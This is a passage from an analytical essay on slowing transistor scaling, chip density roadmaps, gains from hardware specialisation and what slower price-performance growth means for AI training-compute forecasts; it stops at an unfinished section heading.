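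Forecasts for 2027 show DRAM prices rising or holding steady. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives expected increases of 5% to 10% in the first quarter, shrinking to between zero and 5% a quarter by the second half. Compounded, these increases would leave prices 8% to 31% higher at the end of the year than at the start. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that manufacturers are restricting shipments and that industry sources expect the gap between supply and demand to widen in 2027. If manufacturers keep restricting supply once they can produce more, high prices would reflect their market power rather than a lack of factories.

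Prices of older products can also help separate the causes. A shortage raises the price of every chip that can do the job, including five-year-old ones, whereas higher manufacturing costs at 2 nm should mainly raise the price of 2 nm chips. If H100 rents fall back below $2 while the newest chips stay expensive for their performance, higher manufacturing costs would become a more likely explanation.

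For logic chips, the best test would be the price of a 2 nm transistor once the process is mature and TSMC faces a serious competitor. Prices in the first years of a node are a poor guide, because fewer of the chips work and capacity is limited. If a transistor still costs more at 2 nm than at 5 nm after several years of competition, the increase is probably permanent. If wafer prices fell and the foundry still earned a healthy profit, that would show that much of today's price is margin.

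## When shrinking might end

The future cost of a transistor depends on wafer prices and on how much denser chips can still get. Most forecasts of when shrinking will end give little more than a date. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* is more useful because it gives the whole calculation, so readers can check the steps.

### Epoch's model of GPU speed

Epoch AI used data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. It looked for features that plausibly cause a GPU to be faster and that change steadily over time, and settled on two, the number of cores and the process size (the length in the node's name). Together they account for 95% of the variation in 32-bit speed. The fitted equation is

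log₁₀(operations per second) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size in nm)

Doubling the cores raises the speed by 89%. Halving the process size with the same number of cores raises it by 32%.

A second set of equations projects forward the number of cores, which had doubled every 2.7 years, and the process size, which had halved every 4.8 years. With these trends, the first equation gives a doubling time of about 2.4 years for the typical GPU's speed, and extra cores account for four-fifths of the growth. The fastest GPUs doubled in speed every 2.7 years.

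The model then limits both the process size and the number of transistors per core. Epoch draws the smallest process size at random from a distribution with a median of 1.5 nm and almost all of its values between 0.9 and 3.2 nm. It treats 0.7 nm as a hard boundary because researchers made a transistor with a fin about that wide in 2020, and a silicon atom is not much smaller. Once transistors stop shrinking, designers can still add cores by building each one from fewer transistors, down to a minimum. In the data, no GPU had fewer than 600,000 transistors per core, and those used for machine learning had at least 2.4 million. Epoch assumed that the minimum probably lies between these two figures.

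Epoch ran the projection 1,000 times with different limits. In the median run, process size stops falling in 2030 and the number of cores stops rising in 2033. The fastest GPUs level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second at 32-bit precision.

Epoch doesn't say why it forecast speed rather than price. It is probably because engineering ties speed to transistor size and the number of cores, whereas price also depends on competition and demand, which have no physical limit. Epoch does say that price-performance is what ultimately matters, and it roughly converts its forecast to 10^22 to 10^23 operations per dollar, assuming constant prices and three years of use. But it mistakenly gives the total for a whole card as the figure per dollar, since a GPU that does 10^14 operations a second performs about 10^22 in three years. Dividing by the price of a $1,600 card gives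 about 6 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^19 operations per dollar.

### How the model has held up

In a quick test on two newer graphics cards, the first equation underestimates the speed of both. Nvidia's RTX 4090, from 2022, has 16,384 cores and is made with a 5 nm-class process. The equation predicts 46 trillion operations a second, but the card does 83 trillion. The RTX 5090, from 2025, has 21,760 cores and is made with the same class of process. The equation predicts 60 trillion, but the card does about 105 trillion.

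Both cards are about 1.8 times as fast as predicted because their clock rates are higher than the equation implies. Each core can do one multiplication and one addition per cycle, so the peak speed of these cards is 2 × cores × clock rate. The equation leaves out clock rate and in effect uses process size in its place. For the RTX 4090, it implies a clock rate of 1.4 GHz, but the card runs at about 2.5 GHz. An error of this size matters little for a forecast that spans a factor of ten.

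The RTX 5090 has therefore just passed the bottom of Epoch's range. It is about a quarter faster than the RTX 4090, while Epoch's trend for the fastest GPUs implies a gain of about 80% over the same interval. This is a single pair of cards, and both use the same class of manufacturing process. The small gain fits the idea that speed grows slowly without smaller transistors, but it can't show that a plateau has begun.

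The larger problem is that the limit applies to the smallest real dimension of a transistor, which isn't always the same one. Epoch knew that process size is a "made-up term", but found that it had tracked this dimension closely enough. The published limits that Epoch collected include 3 nm for gate length, 1.3 nm for insulator thickness and 0.7 nm for fin width. None of these figures limits how closely transistors can sit together, which determines how many fit on a chip.

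Epoch's own figures show how far the names had drifted from density by 2021. The number of transistors on a GPU doubled every 2.7 years, or 13-fold in a decade, while the average chip roughly doubled in area. Density therefore rose between six- and sevenfold. If process size measured a real length, density would have risen 18-fold. (Epoch says the square of the process size halved every 3.23 years, but if a length halves every 4.76 years, its square halves every 2.38.)

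TSMC plans to start making chips with its 1.4 nm-class process in 2028, which would take the industry past Epoch's median limit of 1.5 nm, at least in name. In effect, the model predicts when node names will reach the size of an atom. Epoch also left out heat, which could bring the plateau forward or lower it; three-dimensional chips, which could raise it; and the possibility that shrinking would slow before it stopped, which would delay it. Epoch's range for the final speed may still be right, but its dates deserve little weight.

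### The size of a 2 nm transistor

Designers build logic circuits from standard cells, small ready-made blocks that sit in rows. A cell's area depends on the gate pitch, which is the distance from one gate to the next, and the cell height, which is the height of a row. Engineers multiply the two to get a footprint for comparing processes, although real cells are several gate pitches wide.

Intel's 18A process has a gate pitch of 50 nm, and its densest cells are 160 nm high, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (2026). Jones (2025) notes in *IEDM 2025* that TSMC's conference paper on N2, its 2 nm process, gave no pitches. TrendForce's *Rapidus 2HP Reportedly Surpasses Intel 18A Logic Density* (2025) cites a report of a 45 nm gate pitch and a cell height of 138 nm.

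Estimates of density also differ. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared* gives figures from the analysis firm TechInsights that are about 30% higher than the ones TrendForce reports:

| Process | Footprint | Density, TechInsights (million transistors per mm²) | Density, TrendForce (million transistors per mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N2 | 45 × 138 nm | 313 | 236 |
| Intel 18A | 50 × 160 nm | 238 | 184 |
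| Samsung SF2 | – | 231 | – |

Both sources give TSMC a transistor density roughly 30% higher than Intel's, so they differ mostly in their absolute figures. Their estimates imply that a transistor in N2's densest logic takes up 3,200 to 4,200 square nanometres, the area of a square with sides of 57 to 65 nm.

Comparing N2 with N7, the 7 nm process that TSMC introduced in 2018, gives an estimate of the recent pace. Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* gives N7 a gate pitch of 57 nm and a cell height of 240 nm. The footprint fell from 13,680 to 6,210 square nanometres by late 2025, when N2 entered volume production. It therefore shrank by a factor of 2.2 in seven and a half years, or halved every 6.6 years. Angstronomics puts N7's density at 90.6 million transistors per square millimetre. If that is comparable with TrendForce's figure for N2, density doubled every 5.4 years. Together, these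 estimates suggest that area halved about every six years, roughly a third of the pace that Moore expected in 1975.

### Plans for the next fifteen years

TSMC's published plans are slower still. According to TSMC (2026), the A14 process will enter production in 2028 and a slightly smaller version, A13, in 2029. *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that A14 will fit 1.23 times as much logic into a given area as N2, and that A13 will save another 6% of the area. Density would therefore rise about 1.3-fold in the four years from N2 to A13, a rate that doubles it about every ten years.

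The next process is A10, which is 1 nm-class. *TSMC ускорила разработку 1-нм техпроцесса на полгода* (2026), an iXBT article from December, reports that TSMC has cut A10's development time from 28 months to 22, but gives no production date. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030* says A10 or A11 will probably be TSMC's first process to use ASML's larger-aperture machines.

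Intel plans to use those machines earlier, for its 14A process. It expects 14A to be ready in 2027 or 2028, with 1.3 times the density of 18A, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung*. Samsung plans a 1.4 nm process for 2027. Both dates could easily slip. Intel cancelled its 20A node in 2024, and Samsung is still trying to raise the share of working chips at 2 nm.

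For the 2030s, imec publishes a detailed roadmap for the industry. The footprints and gains below follow from its gate pitches and cell heights, as Tom's Hardware reports them:

| Node | Expected | Gate pitch | Cell height | Footprint | Density gain over previous node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | Now | 48 nm | 132 nm | 6,336 nm² | – |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 5,175 nm² | 1.22× |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 4,116 nm² | 1.26× |
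| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 3,360 nm² | 1.23× |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2,688 nm² | 1.25× |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 1,950 nm² | 1.38× |

Each node used to double density, but on imec's roadmap each adds about a quarter. The gate pitch, or spacing between gates, hardly changes after 2030. Almost all of the gain comes from shorter cells, mostly from rearranging them. Engineers measure a cell's height in tracks, the lanes in which its wires run. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) reports that cells go from six tracks to three, which alone halves their footprint. Closer wires raise density by a factor of about 1.3 and closer gates by about 1.2, so smaller features would raise density only about 1.6-fold over twelve years.

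Getting down to three tracks requires stacking the two transistors of a CMOS pair, which imec expects from about A7 onwards. The technique is still far from mass production. In imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies*, the share of lower transistors that survived processing rose from 45% to 85%. That is good progress for a laboratory, but nearly all of the billions of transistors in a processor have to work.

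imec's dates have also kept moving. An early version of the roadmap had the 0.2 nm node, A2, arriving in 2036, according to Bits&Chips. By the time of PC Gamer's *New chip industry roadmap* it was 2039, and the version of May 2026 says about 2041. Mujtaba, in *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034*, describes another imec roadmap from 2026 that has it in 2043, and that date is for the end of development rather than the start of production.

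### How many halvings are left

Some people think the stated limits greatly understate what is possible. They mainly argue that most of the limits apply to one part of the transistor, such as the length of its gate, while other things take up most of the area. Even if a gate can never be shorter than 5 nm, a transistor that takes up a square 60 nm wide has a lot of room to shrink. Epoch AI cites a 2021 analysis in which the blogger Veedrac considered a range of physical and manufacturing constraints and concluded that density could probably rise another 20- to 100-fold. The upper figure depends on stacking layers of circuits without losing much space to wiring and power.

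Delays in roadmaps can even support this view. The industry has moved its roadmap target for lines 8 nm wide from 2028 to 2033, partly because designers found easier ways to save space. For instance, moving the power wires to the back of the chip makes cells smaller without shrinking any critical dimension. A postponed target may therefore mean that manufacturers didn't need it yet.

The number of halvings between today's transistor and a limit is

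halvings = log₂(area today ÷ area at the limit)

For imec's A3 cell this is log₂(6,336 ÷ 1,950), or 1.7. At six years per halving, A3 is ten years away, slightly sooner than imec expects. At the ten-year pace of TSMC's plans, it is 17 years away. The same calculation for the other limits gives:

| Stated limit | Remaining reduction in area | Halvings | Years at 6 per halving | Years at 10 per halving |
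|---|---|---|---|---|
| imec's A3 cell | 3.2× | 1.7 | 10 | 17 |
| Epoch's 0.7 nm, if "2 nm" were a real length | 8.2× | 3.0 | 18 | 30 |
| Veedrac's lower estimate | 13× | 3.7 | 22 | 37 |
| Veedrac's upper estimate | 67× | 6.1 | 36 | 61 |

Veedrac's estimates date from 2021, so the table divides them by 1.5, roughly the gain in density from TSMC's 5 nm process to N2.

The pace of shrinking matters more than its final limit for forecasting price-performance over the next decade or two. Halving transistor area every six years raises density by 12% a year, and halving it every ten years raises density by 7%, whether the limit is two halvings away or six. Rising wafer prices then offset some or all of the gain. Having plenty of room left to shrink would matter if it let the industry speed up again, but there is little sign of that so far. On-chip memory, for example, gains less than 20% in density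 at the 2 nm generation.

### Earlier predictions of the end

Anyone who predicts an end to shrinking has to explain why earlier predictions failed. Lo (2008), in *Why Quantum Information Processing*, extrapolated that the number of impurity atoms in a transistor would fall to about one by 2020, after which the trend would make no sense. The extrapolation was reasonable, but manufacturers have since learned to leave the channel undoped. Lo also repeated a projection that a chip factory might cost $40 billion by 2010, which is more than even a large 2 nm factory costs today.

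The best-known failed forecast came from the industry's official roadmap, which in 2016 predicted that transistors would stop shrinking by 2021, according to MIT Technology Review's *Chip Makers Admit Transistors Are About to Stop Shrinking* (2016). Two years earlier, the same roadmap had forecast that gates would keep shrinking until at least 2028, according to Digital News Asia's *Doomsday prediction for transistors*. The edition that predicted the end also included a complaint about such predictions. A passage quoted in *Looking to the Future* says that claims of the end had appeared every five to ten years since the 1980s, and that each time one method of scaling ran out, another took over.

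These failures are a good reason not to predict an end date from a single obstacle, since engineers often find a way round it. They are much weaker evidence that shrinking will continue at a useful pace. Optimistic forecasts have failed too. In 2020, imec's *Five trends will shape future semiconductor technology landscape* predicted that density would roughly follow Moore's law for another eight to ten years. Doubling every two years would have made chips almost seven times as dense by the end of 2025, but TSMC's became about 1.5 times as dense. The industry roadmap that was too pessimistic about 2021 also forecast, according to HPCwire, that transistors with gates surrounding the channel would arrive in about 2019. Samsung introduced them in 2022, and TSMC and Intel in 2025.

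The roadmap's 2016 forecast was that smaller transistors would no longer be worth the cost after 2021, not that they would be impossible. It also predicted that density would keep rising through vertical layering, as Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016) noted. The forecast was wrong about what manufacturers would do, since they kept shrinking transistors, but it was close to right about the economics. At reported wafer prices, a transistor made at 2 nm costs about a third more than one made at 5 nm, the most advanced process in mass production in 2021.

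## Gains that do not need smaller transistors

TSMC's plans imply that transistor density will grow only about 7% a year, so if price-performance is to keep rising quickly, most of the growth has to come from elsewhere. Designers can get more work out of each transistor, use numbers with fewer bits, or put more silicon, memory and power into each package. Nvidia's recent chips show how much these methods have contributed so far.

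### Two generations of Nvidia chips

In their essay *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) compared two of Nvidia's eight-GPU servers, the A100 server of 2020 and the H100 server of 2023. The number of transistors rose from 432 billion to 640 billion, nearly all of it from higher density, since the two chips are almost the same size. The server's price rose slightly faster, from $226,000 to $349,000 in 2023 dollars, so each transistor became about 4% more expensive. Yet 16-bit speed rose 3.2-fold, and speed per dollar rose 2.1-fold.

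The speed of a chip is the product of three quantities:

operations per second = transistors × clock rate × operations per transistor per clock cycle

From Nvidia's A100 to its H100, the number of transistors rose by a factor of about 1.5, clock speed by about 1.4, and arithmetic per transistor per clock cycle by about 1.5. Each transistor therefore did roughly twice as much arithmetic per second, with about half of the gain coming from the faster clock and half from better design.

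The same calculation for the B300 of 2025 gives a very different result. The B300 consists of two dies, or pieces of silicon, in one package, with 208 billion transistors according to Nvidia. It uses a refined version of the H100's manufacturing process, so it is a good test of what Nvidia can do without a new one. The B300's price is harder to establish. In Epoch AI's spending data, the GB300, which uses the same silicon, offers 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar. Its unusually fast 4-bit arithmetic accounts for a factor of about 1.56, which leaves a gain of about 1.5 for a fixed number format and implies a price about 1.5 times the H100's.

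| | A100 to H100 | H100 to B300 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 3.2× | 2.3× |
| Area of silicon | 1.0× | about 2× |
| Transistors per area | 1.5× | about 1.3× |
| Operations per transistor | 2.2× | 0.9× |
| Price | 1.5× | about 1.5× |
| 16-bit operations per dollar | 2.1× | about 1.5× |
| Power | 1.7× | 1.6× |
| 16-bit operations per watt | 1.8× | 1.4× |

In 16-bit arithmetic, the B300 is faster than the H100 only because it has more transistors, and it does slightly fewer operations per second with each one. Some of its transistors serve the new 4-bit format, which a 16-bit comparison leaves out. In 4-bit arithmetic, the B300 does about seven times as many operations per second as the H100 does in 8-bit arithmetic, the shortest format the H100's matrix units support.

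Buyers of the B300 also got about 70% more transistors per dollar, although the manufacturing process had hardly changed. Silicon makes up less than 2% of the price of a chip like the H100, so Nvidia could more than double the silicon and still raise the price by only half. The gain reflects Nvidia's pricing more than cheaper manufacturing.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conclude that progress was already slowing before the H100, because the previous step, from the V100 to the A100, raised speed fivefold and speed per dollar 4.1-fold. But their figures for the A100 and H100 include a doubling from sparsity, the shortcut that skips zeros, which the V100 doesn't have. Without sparsity, the step from the V100 to the A100 raised speed 2.5-fold and speed per dollar about twofold, much the same as the step from the A100 to the H100.

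This correction also changes the measured gains from chip design. Operations per transistor changed by factors of about 1.0, 2.2 and 0.9 over the three steps from the V100 to the B300. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculate that design alone will bring a roughly sevenfold gain in 15 years if it keeps adding 50% every three years, though they expect that rate to slow. Even the 50% starting rate looks doubtful, because only one of the three steps brought a large gain.

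### Matrix units

Tensor cores and similar matrix units save energy by spreading the overhead of handling an instruction over many calculations. Slides from a January 2026 talk at Stanford by the computer architect John Hennessy give typical figures of 1.1 picojoules for a 16-bit multiplication and 20 to 40 picojoules per instruction for the control circuits of a general-purpose processor. Nvidia's first tensor cores each did 64 multiplications and additions per clock cycle. If one instruction directs all 64, the overhead falls to about half a picojoule for each.

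Matrix multiplication also reuses its data. Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers in the usual way takes n³ multiplications but only 2n² input numbers, so each number is used in n multiplications. A chip that keeps the numbers close to its arithmetic units avoids most memory accesses, each of which can use more than a thousand times as much energy as a multiplication.

Most of this gain comes only once. In the slides' breakdown of an Intel processor core, control takes up 30% of the area and arithmetic 21%. In Google's second TPU, control takes up only 2% and arithmetic 39%, so designers can't save much more on control. Most of the remaining area is memory and connections, which the arithmetic units need to stay busy. Hennessy concludes that the easy gains from specialised chips have been "largely harvested".

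Competing designs have also converged. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that Google's TPU v4 and Nvidia's A100, made at the same node, were almost equally efficient. They take this as a sign that both were close to the best possible design, or at least that designers had run out of distinctive ideas.

### Shorter numbers

Multiplying numbers with fewer bits takes smaller circuits and less energy. According to the figures in Hennessy's slides, a 32-bit multiplication uses 3.4 times as much energy as a 16-bit one. Shorter numbers also use less memory and memory bandwidth, so they help even when arithmetic isn't the bottleneck.

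Nvidia's data-centre chips went from 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 to 8-bit in 2022 and 4-bit in 2024. The two halvings gave a fourfold gain in eight years, or 19% a year. This is a large part of the growth that users of the shortest formats have seen. It can't continue for long, because a 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, and halving its length again would leave four, then two.

Nvidia's 4-bit format needs 4.5 bits of storage per number, because each block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor. With 2-bit numbers, the same scale factor would add 25% to the storage. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider further reductions implausible for both physical and functional reasons. Two more halvings, to one bit, would in any case bring at most another factor of four.

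### Larger packages

A lithography machine can expose at most 858 square millimetres of a wafer at a time, and Nvidia's H100 chip, at 814, is close to that limit. Nvidia got past it by joining two large dies with a fast link, so that software can treat them as one chip. This is faster than using two separate chips for work that moves a lot of data between them. But two dies use twice as much silicon, so the chips made from one wafer can do no more arithmetic in total than before.

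Splitting a chip into smaller dies can save money, because a defect then ruins less silicon. If defects fall at random, then

share of working dies = e^(−area × defects per area)

If 55% of dies the size of an H100 work, then 74% of dies half that size would work, which cuts the cost of working silicon by about a quarter. Halving the size again raises the share to 86% and saves another 14%. The B300 doesn't benefit from this, because its dies are as large as the H100's. Manufacturers also get part of the saving by including spare circuits. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the H100's design has 18,432 cores for 32-bit arithmetic, but the versions on sale use at most 16,896, so Nvidia can switch off faulty ones.

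### Stacked memory and logic

High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked DRAM chips and has far more connections to the processor than ordinary memory. According to the Stanford slides, it has 15 times the bandwidth per channel of ordinary memory modules and uses a quarter of the power per access. It doesn't reduce latency, the wait for the first piece of data, so programs that access memory unpredictably gain little.

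Manufacturers can repeat this improvement by adding stacks and making each one faster. But memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. Between Google's second and seventh TPUs, bandwidth rose about 12-fold and 16-bit arithmetic speed rose 50-fold. Each extra layer in a stack is also another memory chip to pay for, so bandwidth per dollar has grown much more slowly than arithmetic per dollar.

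Stacking processors would shorten the wires between them, but Hennessy's slides list cooling, the density of connections and the share of working chips as obstacles. Stacking finished dies saves no silicon, so it could improve speed and energy use without making each transistor cheaper.

### Higher power

The power rating of Nvidia's top chip rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025. More power lets a chip run more transistors at once or run them faster. Running them faster is an inefficient use of power. If the voltage has to rise in proportion to the clock rate, switching power grows with the cube of the clock rate, so a 10% faster clock takes about 33% more power.

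Power can keep rising for now because electricity costs far less than the chip. But if hardware gets cheaper faster than it gets more efficient, raising the power further will save less and less.

### Why some programs gain little

Amdahl's law limits the benefit of accelerators just as it limits the benefit of extra cores. A program that is 95% parallel can run at most 20 times as fast, because the other 5% takes as long as before. An accelerator 100 times as fast as the ordinary processor speeds up the program by a factor of 16.8, and one 1,000 times as fast speeds it up by a factor of 19.6. Once a user has the first accelerator, a faster ordinary processor would help more than a faster accelerator, but ordinary processors are improving slowly.

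AI work has a similar problem with memory. *Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM, models work typical of large language models as 64% arithmetic, 26% memory traffic and 10% other delays. It estimates that moving a chip from a 12 nm process to a 3 nm one makes the arithmetic about 14.5 times as fast but leaves memory traffic unchanged. If the other delays shrink with the square root of the extra area, by a factor of 2.6, the overall speed-up is

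1 ÷ (0.64 ÷ 14.5 + 0.26 ÷ 1 + 0.10 ÷ 2.6) = 2.9

Under Moore's law, people would traditionally have expected a factor of eight over those three nodes. Doubling the speed of the arithmetic again would raise the result only from 2.9 to 3.1, while tripling the memory bandwidth instead would raise it to 5.9. For this kind of work, more memory bandwidth can therefore bring a larger gain than another generation of smaller transistors.

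### Who gets left behind

In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, Thompson and Spanuth (2019) argue that specialisation will divide computing into a fast lane and a slow lane. Specialised chips suit calculations that are parallel and predictable, need little data from memory and tolerate low precision. A typical GPU runs at about a third of a CPU's clock rate but does about 100 times as many calculations per cycle, so it is much faster at such work and slower at the rest. Databases, for example, are important and widely used but are poorly suited to specialised chips.

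Specialised chips also have to sell enough units to cover the cost of designing them. The 2021 version of the article calculates how many that is. When ordinary processors improved by 48% a year, customers for a specialised chip could often just wait for the next processor. The slower ordinary processors improve, the longer the specialised chip keeps its lead, and the fewer units it has to sell:

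| Speed advantage of the specialised chip | Units needed if CPUs improve 48% a year | Units needed if CPUs improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100× | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 2× | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

The 8% comes from the official price index for microprocessors, which probably missed much of the improvement. Flamm's benchmark data suggest improvement of 18% to 25% a year if chip prices were flat, so the true thresholds were probably between the two columns. Even so, specialisation became worthwhile for many more uses. Scientists with rare calculations, and small firms that can't pool their demand, remain below the threshold unless a cloud company builds a chip and rents it to them.

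Thompson and Spanuth also expect the division to reinforce itself. As the best customers leave for specialised chips, ordinary processors earn less, manufacturers invest less in them, and more customers leave. The evidence since then is mixed. They projected that, on existing trends, the most advanced manufacturing would support only one company by some time between 2026 and 2032, and argued from this that new nodes would have to arrive more slowly. New nodes are arriving more slowly, but three companies still make the most advanced chips, partly because AI has brought in so much money. Nvidia's revenue in one quarter of 2026, $115.8 billion, was a third of what the whole chip industry earned in 2016.

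AI chips use the same factories and processes as ordinary processors, so their sales have so far helped to pay for improvements in ordinary processors. Users of ordinary processors have suffered more from competing with AI companies for memory and data-centre space. This problem differs from the one Thompson and Spanuth describe, and it could ease when memory and data-centre space become less scarce.

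### Diminishing returns to specialisation

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, tried to measure how much specialised chips owe to design and how much to better transistors. They used data sheets for 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to model what a chip of a given size, node and power should be able to do. Then they divided each specialised chip's actual improvement by the improvement the model predicts:

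return to specialisation = total gain ÷ gain expected from the hardware

Chips for mining Bitcoin are the clearest case, because they do one fixed calculation. Between 2012 and 2016 their speed per square millimetre rose 510-fold. Better transistors accounted for a factor of 307 and better design for only 1.7. The earlier move from ordinary processors to the first dedicated chips brought a far larger gain, but only once. Design also contributed little to later gains in other chips. Video-decoding chips became up to 64 times as fast, but the best of them used their transistors slightly less effectively than the oldest. GPUs made at the 16 nm node drew game frames 13 to 16 times as fast as those made at 65 nm, and better design accounted for a factor of 1.0 to 1.6.

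Neural networks were an exception. Designers using reprogrammable chips improved the return up to sixfold within about four years, probably because the field was new and people were still finding better ways to run the networks. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected the return to level off as the field matured. Nvidia's later record partly fits their account. It shows a roughly tenfold jump when the company introduced 16-bit hardware and tensor cores, followed by uneven gains in operations per transistor.

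Their forecasts of the final limit have held up less well. They projected that graphics chips would become only 1.4 to 2.5 times as fast as the best ones at the time, and chips for neural networks 2.1 to 3.4 times. They assumed that 5 nm would be the last node, and that a GPU would have at most 815 square millimetres of silicon and use at most 345 watts. The most advanced node is now 2 nm, and the B300 GPU has about twice that area and uses three times that power. These changes are consistent with the main finding, because they are further cases of chips gaining speed from more hardware.

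*Defying Moore* is more optimistic about design. It describes Galileo, a chip for a 12 nm process that leaves out features AI doesn't need, such as most 64-bit arithmetic, and sends data to the arithmetic units before they request it. In the article's modelling, Galileo outperforms the A100 and H100, although both use more advanced processes. If a real chip performed as modelled, Nvidia's designs would be further from the limit than their similarity to Google's suggests. But modelled chips often lose some of their advantage in production, and a chip also needs software that keeps it busy.

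### Software and algorithms

Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There's plenty of room at the Top*, see much more room for improvement outside manufacturing. They divide it into better software, better algorithms and simpler or more specialised hardware. Their best-known example multiplies two matrices on an 18-core Intel processor, starting from a simple program in Python, a popular but slow language. Hennessy (2020) breaks the improvement into four steps:

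| Change | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Rewriting the program in C, a faster language | 50× |
| Using all 18 cores | 7× |
| Arranging the data to suit the processor's memory | 20× |
| Using instructions that handle several numbers at once | 9× |
| All four | 63,000× |

The same gain from hardware would have taken 70 years at Intel's pace of improvement after 2005, which was 17% a year for a single task. The processor can do the same number of operations per dollar as before, but the simple program was wasting nearly all of them.

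The matrix multiplication example overstates the gain that most users can expect. Anyone who multiplies large matrices professionally already uses a library that experts have optimised. Nvidia supplies such libraries for AI, so AI developers already have most of this gain. More of it probably remains in ordinary business software, whose users Thompson and Spanuth expect to see slower improvement. But programmers have to find the waste in each program separately, which is worth their time only if the program runs often enough. The abstract of "There's plenty of room at the Top" describes future gains as "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic" and subject to diminishing returns.

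A new algorithm, by contrast, can reduce the amount of work a program has to do, and a discovery in one field doesn't use up the possibilities in another. But such discoveries don't come on a regular schedule, and a better algorithm for one problem speeds up only the programs that solve that problem, whereas shrinking transistors used to speed up almost every program every two or three years.

### How long the gains can last

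The methods differ in how often designers can use them again:

| Source | What remains | Can it repeat? |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix units | Up to 2.6× if arithmetic filled a chip like the second TPU | Mostly once |
| Shorter numbers | Up to 4× | At most two more halvings |
| Smaller dies | Up to 1.8× in silicon cost if 55% of large dies work now | Once, in shrinking steps |
| More dies per package | No fixed limit | Yes, but silicon costs rise in step |
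| Stacked memory | No fixed limit | Yes, but memory costs rise too |
| Higher power | Depends on cooling and electricity prices | For a while |
| Software and algorithms | Varies by program | Yes, but irregularly |

At their upper limits, the first two gains would together allow about ten times as much arithmetic from the same silicon. That could replace shrinking for roughly nine years if operations per dollar grow 30% a year, close to the long-run trend for GPUs. But no chip can consist entirely of arithmetic units, and 1-bit numbers may never be good enough for most models. Halving the number format once more and increasing the share of the chip used for arithmetic by 50% would give a factor of three, enough for about four years.

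Denser transistors, fuller use of existing chips and lower profit margins could prolong these gains. Putting more dies and memory in each package could also keep making packages faster for many years, but that lowers the cost of computing only if a package's price rises more slowly than its speed.

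## What slower hardware gains would mean for AI forecasts

Forecasts of artificial intelligence often start from training compute, the total number of operations a developer uses to train a model. More training compute has generally produced more capable models, so a slower fall in the cost of computing could also slow AI. How much it would do so depends on spending. If a training run lasts as long as before and keeps its chips equally busy, then

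training compute = spending × price-performance

### Where recent growth came from

Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, looked at spending on the largest models. Doubling every eight months means growing 2.8-fold a year. With price-performance growing about 1.4-fold a year, the growth divides up as follows:

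| Factor | Growth per year | Share of growth (in logs) |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 2.8× | 65% |
| Price-performance | 1.4× | 21% |
| Everything else | 1.3× | 14% |
| Training compute | 5× | 100% |

Higher spending therefore contributed about three times as much to the growth in training compute as cheaper computing did. The growth that these two factors don't explain could reflect better use of the chips, shorter number formats or errors in the estimates. If training compute grew fourfold a year, the low end of Epoch's interval, the two factors explain all of the growth.

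Spending seems to have grown more slowly in the last few years. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, uses Epoch's data to 2026 and finds that the cost of the most expensive training run has risen about tenfold since GPT-4 came out in 2023. That is only a doubling each year. Combined with gains in price-performance, it would make training compute grow 2.8-fold a year rather than fivefold. The compute estimates may also be inaccurate. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the company's Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates have typically been too high.

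The computing power used in training runs could not keep growing fivefold a year in any case. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, so a training run's share of that supply would have to double every year.

### When spending stops growing

If spending grows by a factor of s each year and price-performance by a factor of p, then

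years to multiply training compute by R = ln(R) ÷ (ln(s) + ln(p))

For a 2,000-fold increase, this gives:

| Yearly growth in price-performance | Spending grows 2.5× a year | Spending grows 1.5× a year | Spending grows 1.1× a year | Spending is constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 6.9 years | 12.9 years | 27.4 years | 41.7 years |
| 1.4× | 6.1 years | 10.2 years | 17.6 years | 22.6 years |
| 1.5× | 5.8 years | 9.4 years | 15.2 years | 18.7 years |

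While spending grows 2.5-fold a year, a drop in price-performance growth from 1.4-fold to 1.2-fold a year delays the 2,000-fold increase in compute by only ten months. Once spending is constant, the same drop delays it by 19 years.

Spending and price-performance also affect each other. If spending on AI chips stopped growing, chip companies would have less money for research and would gain experience more slowly, so price-performance gains might slow when they mattered most. But weaker demand could also lower profit margins, which would speed up those gains for a while.

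### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

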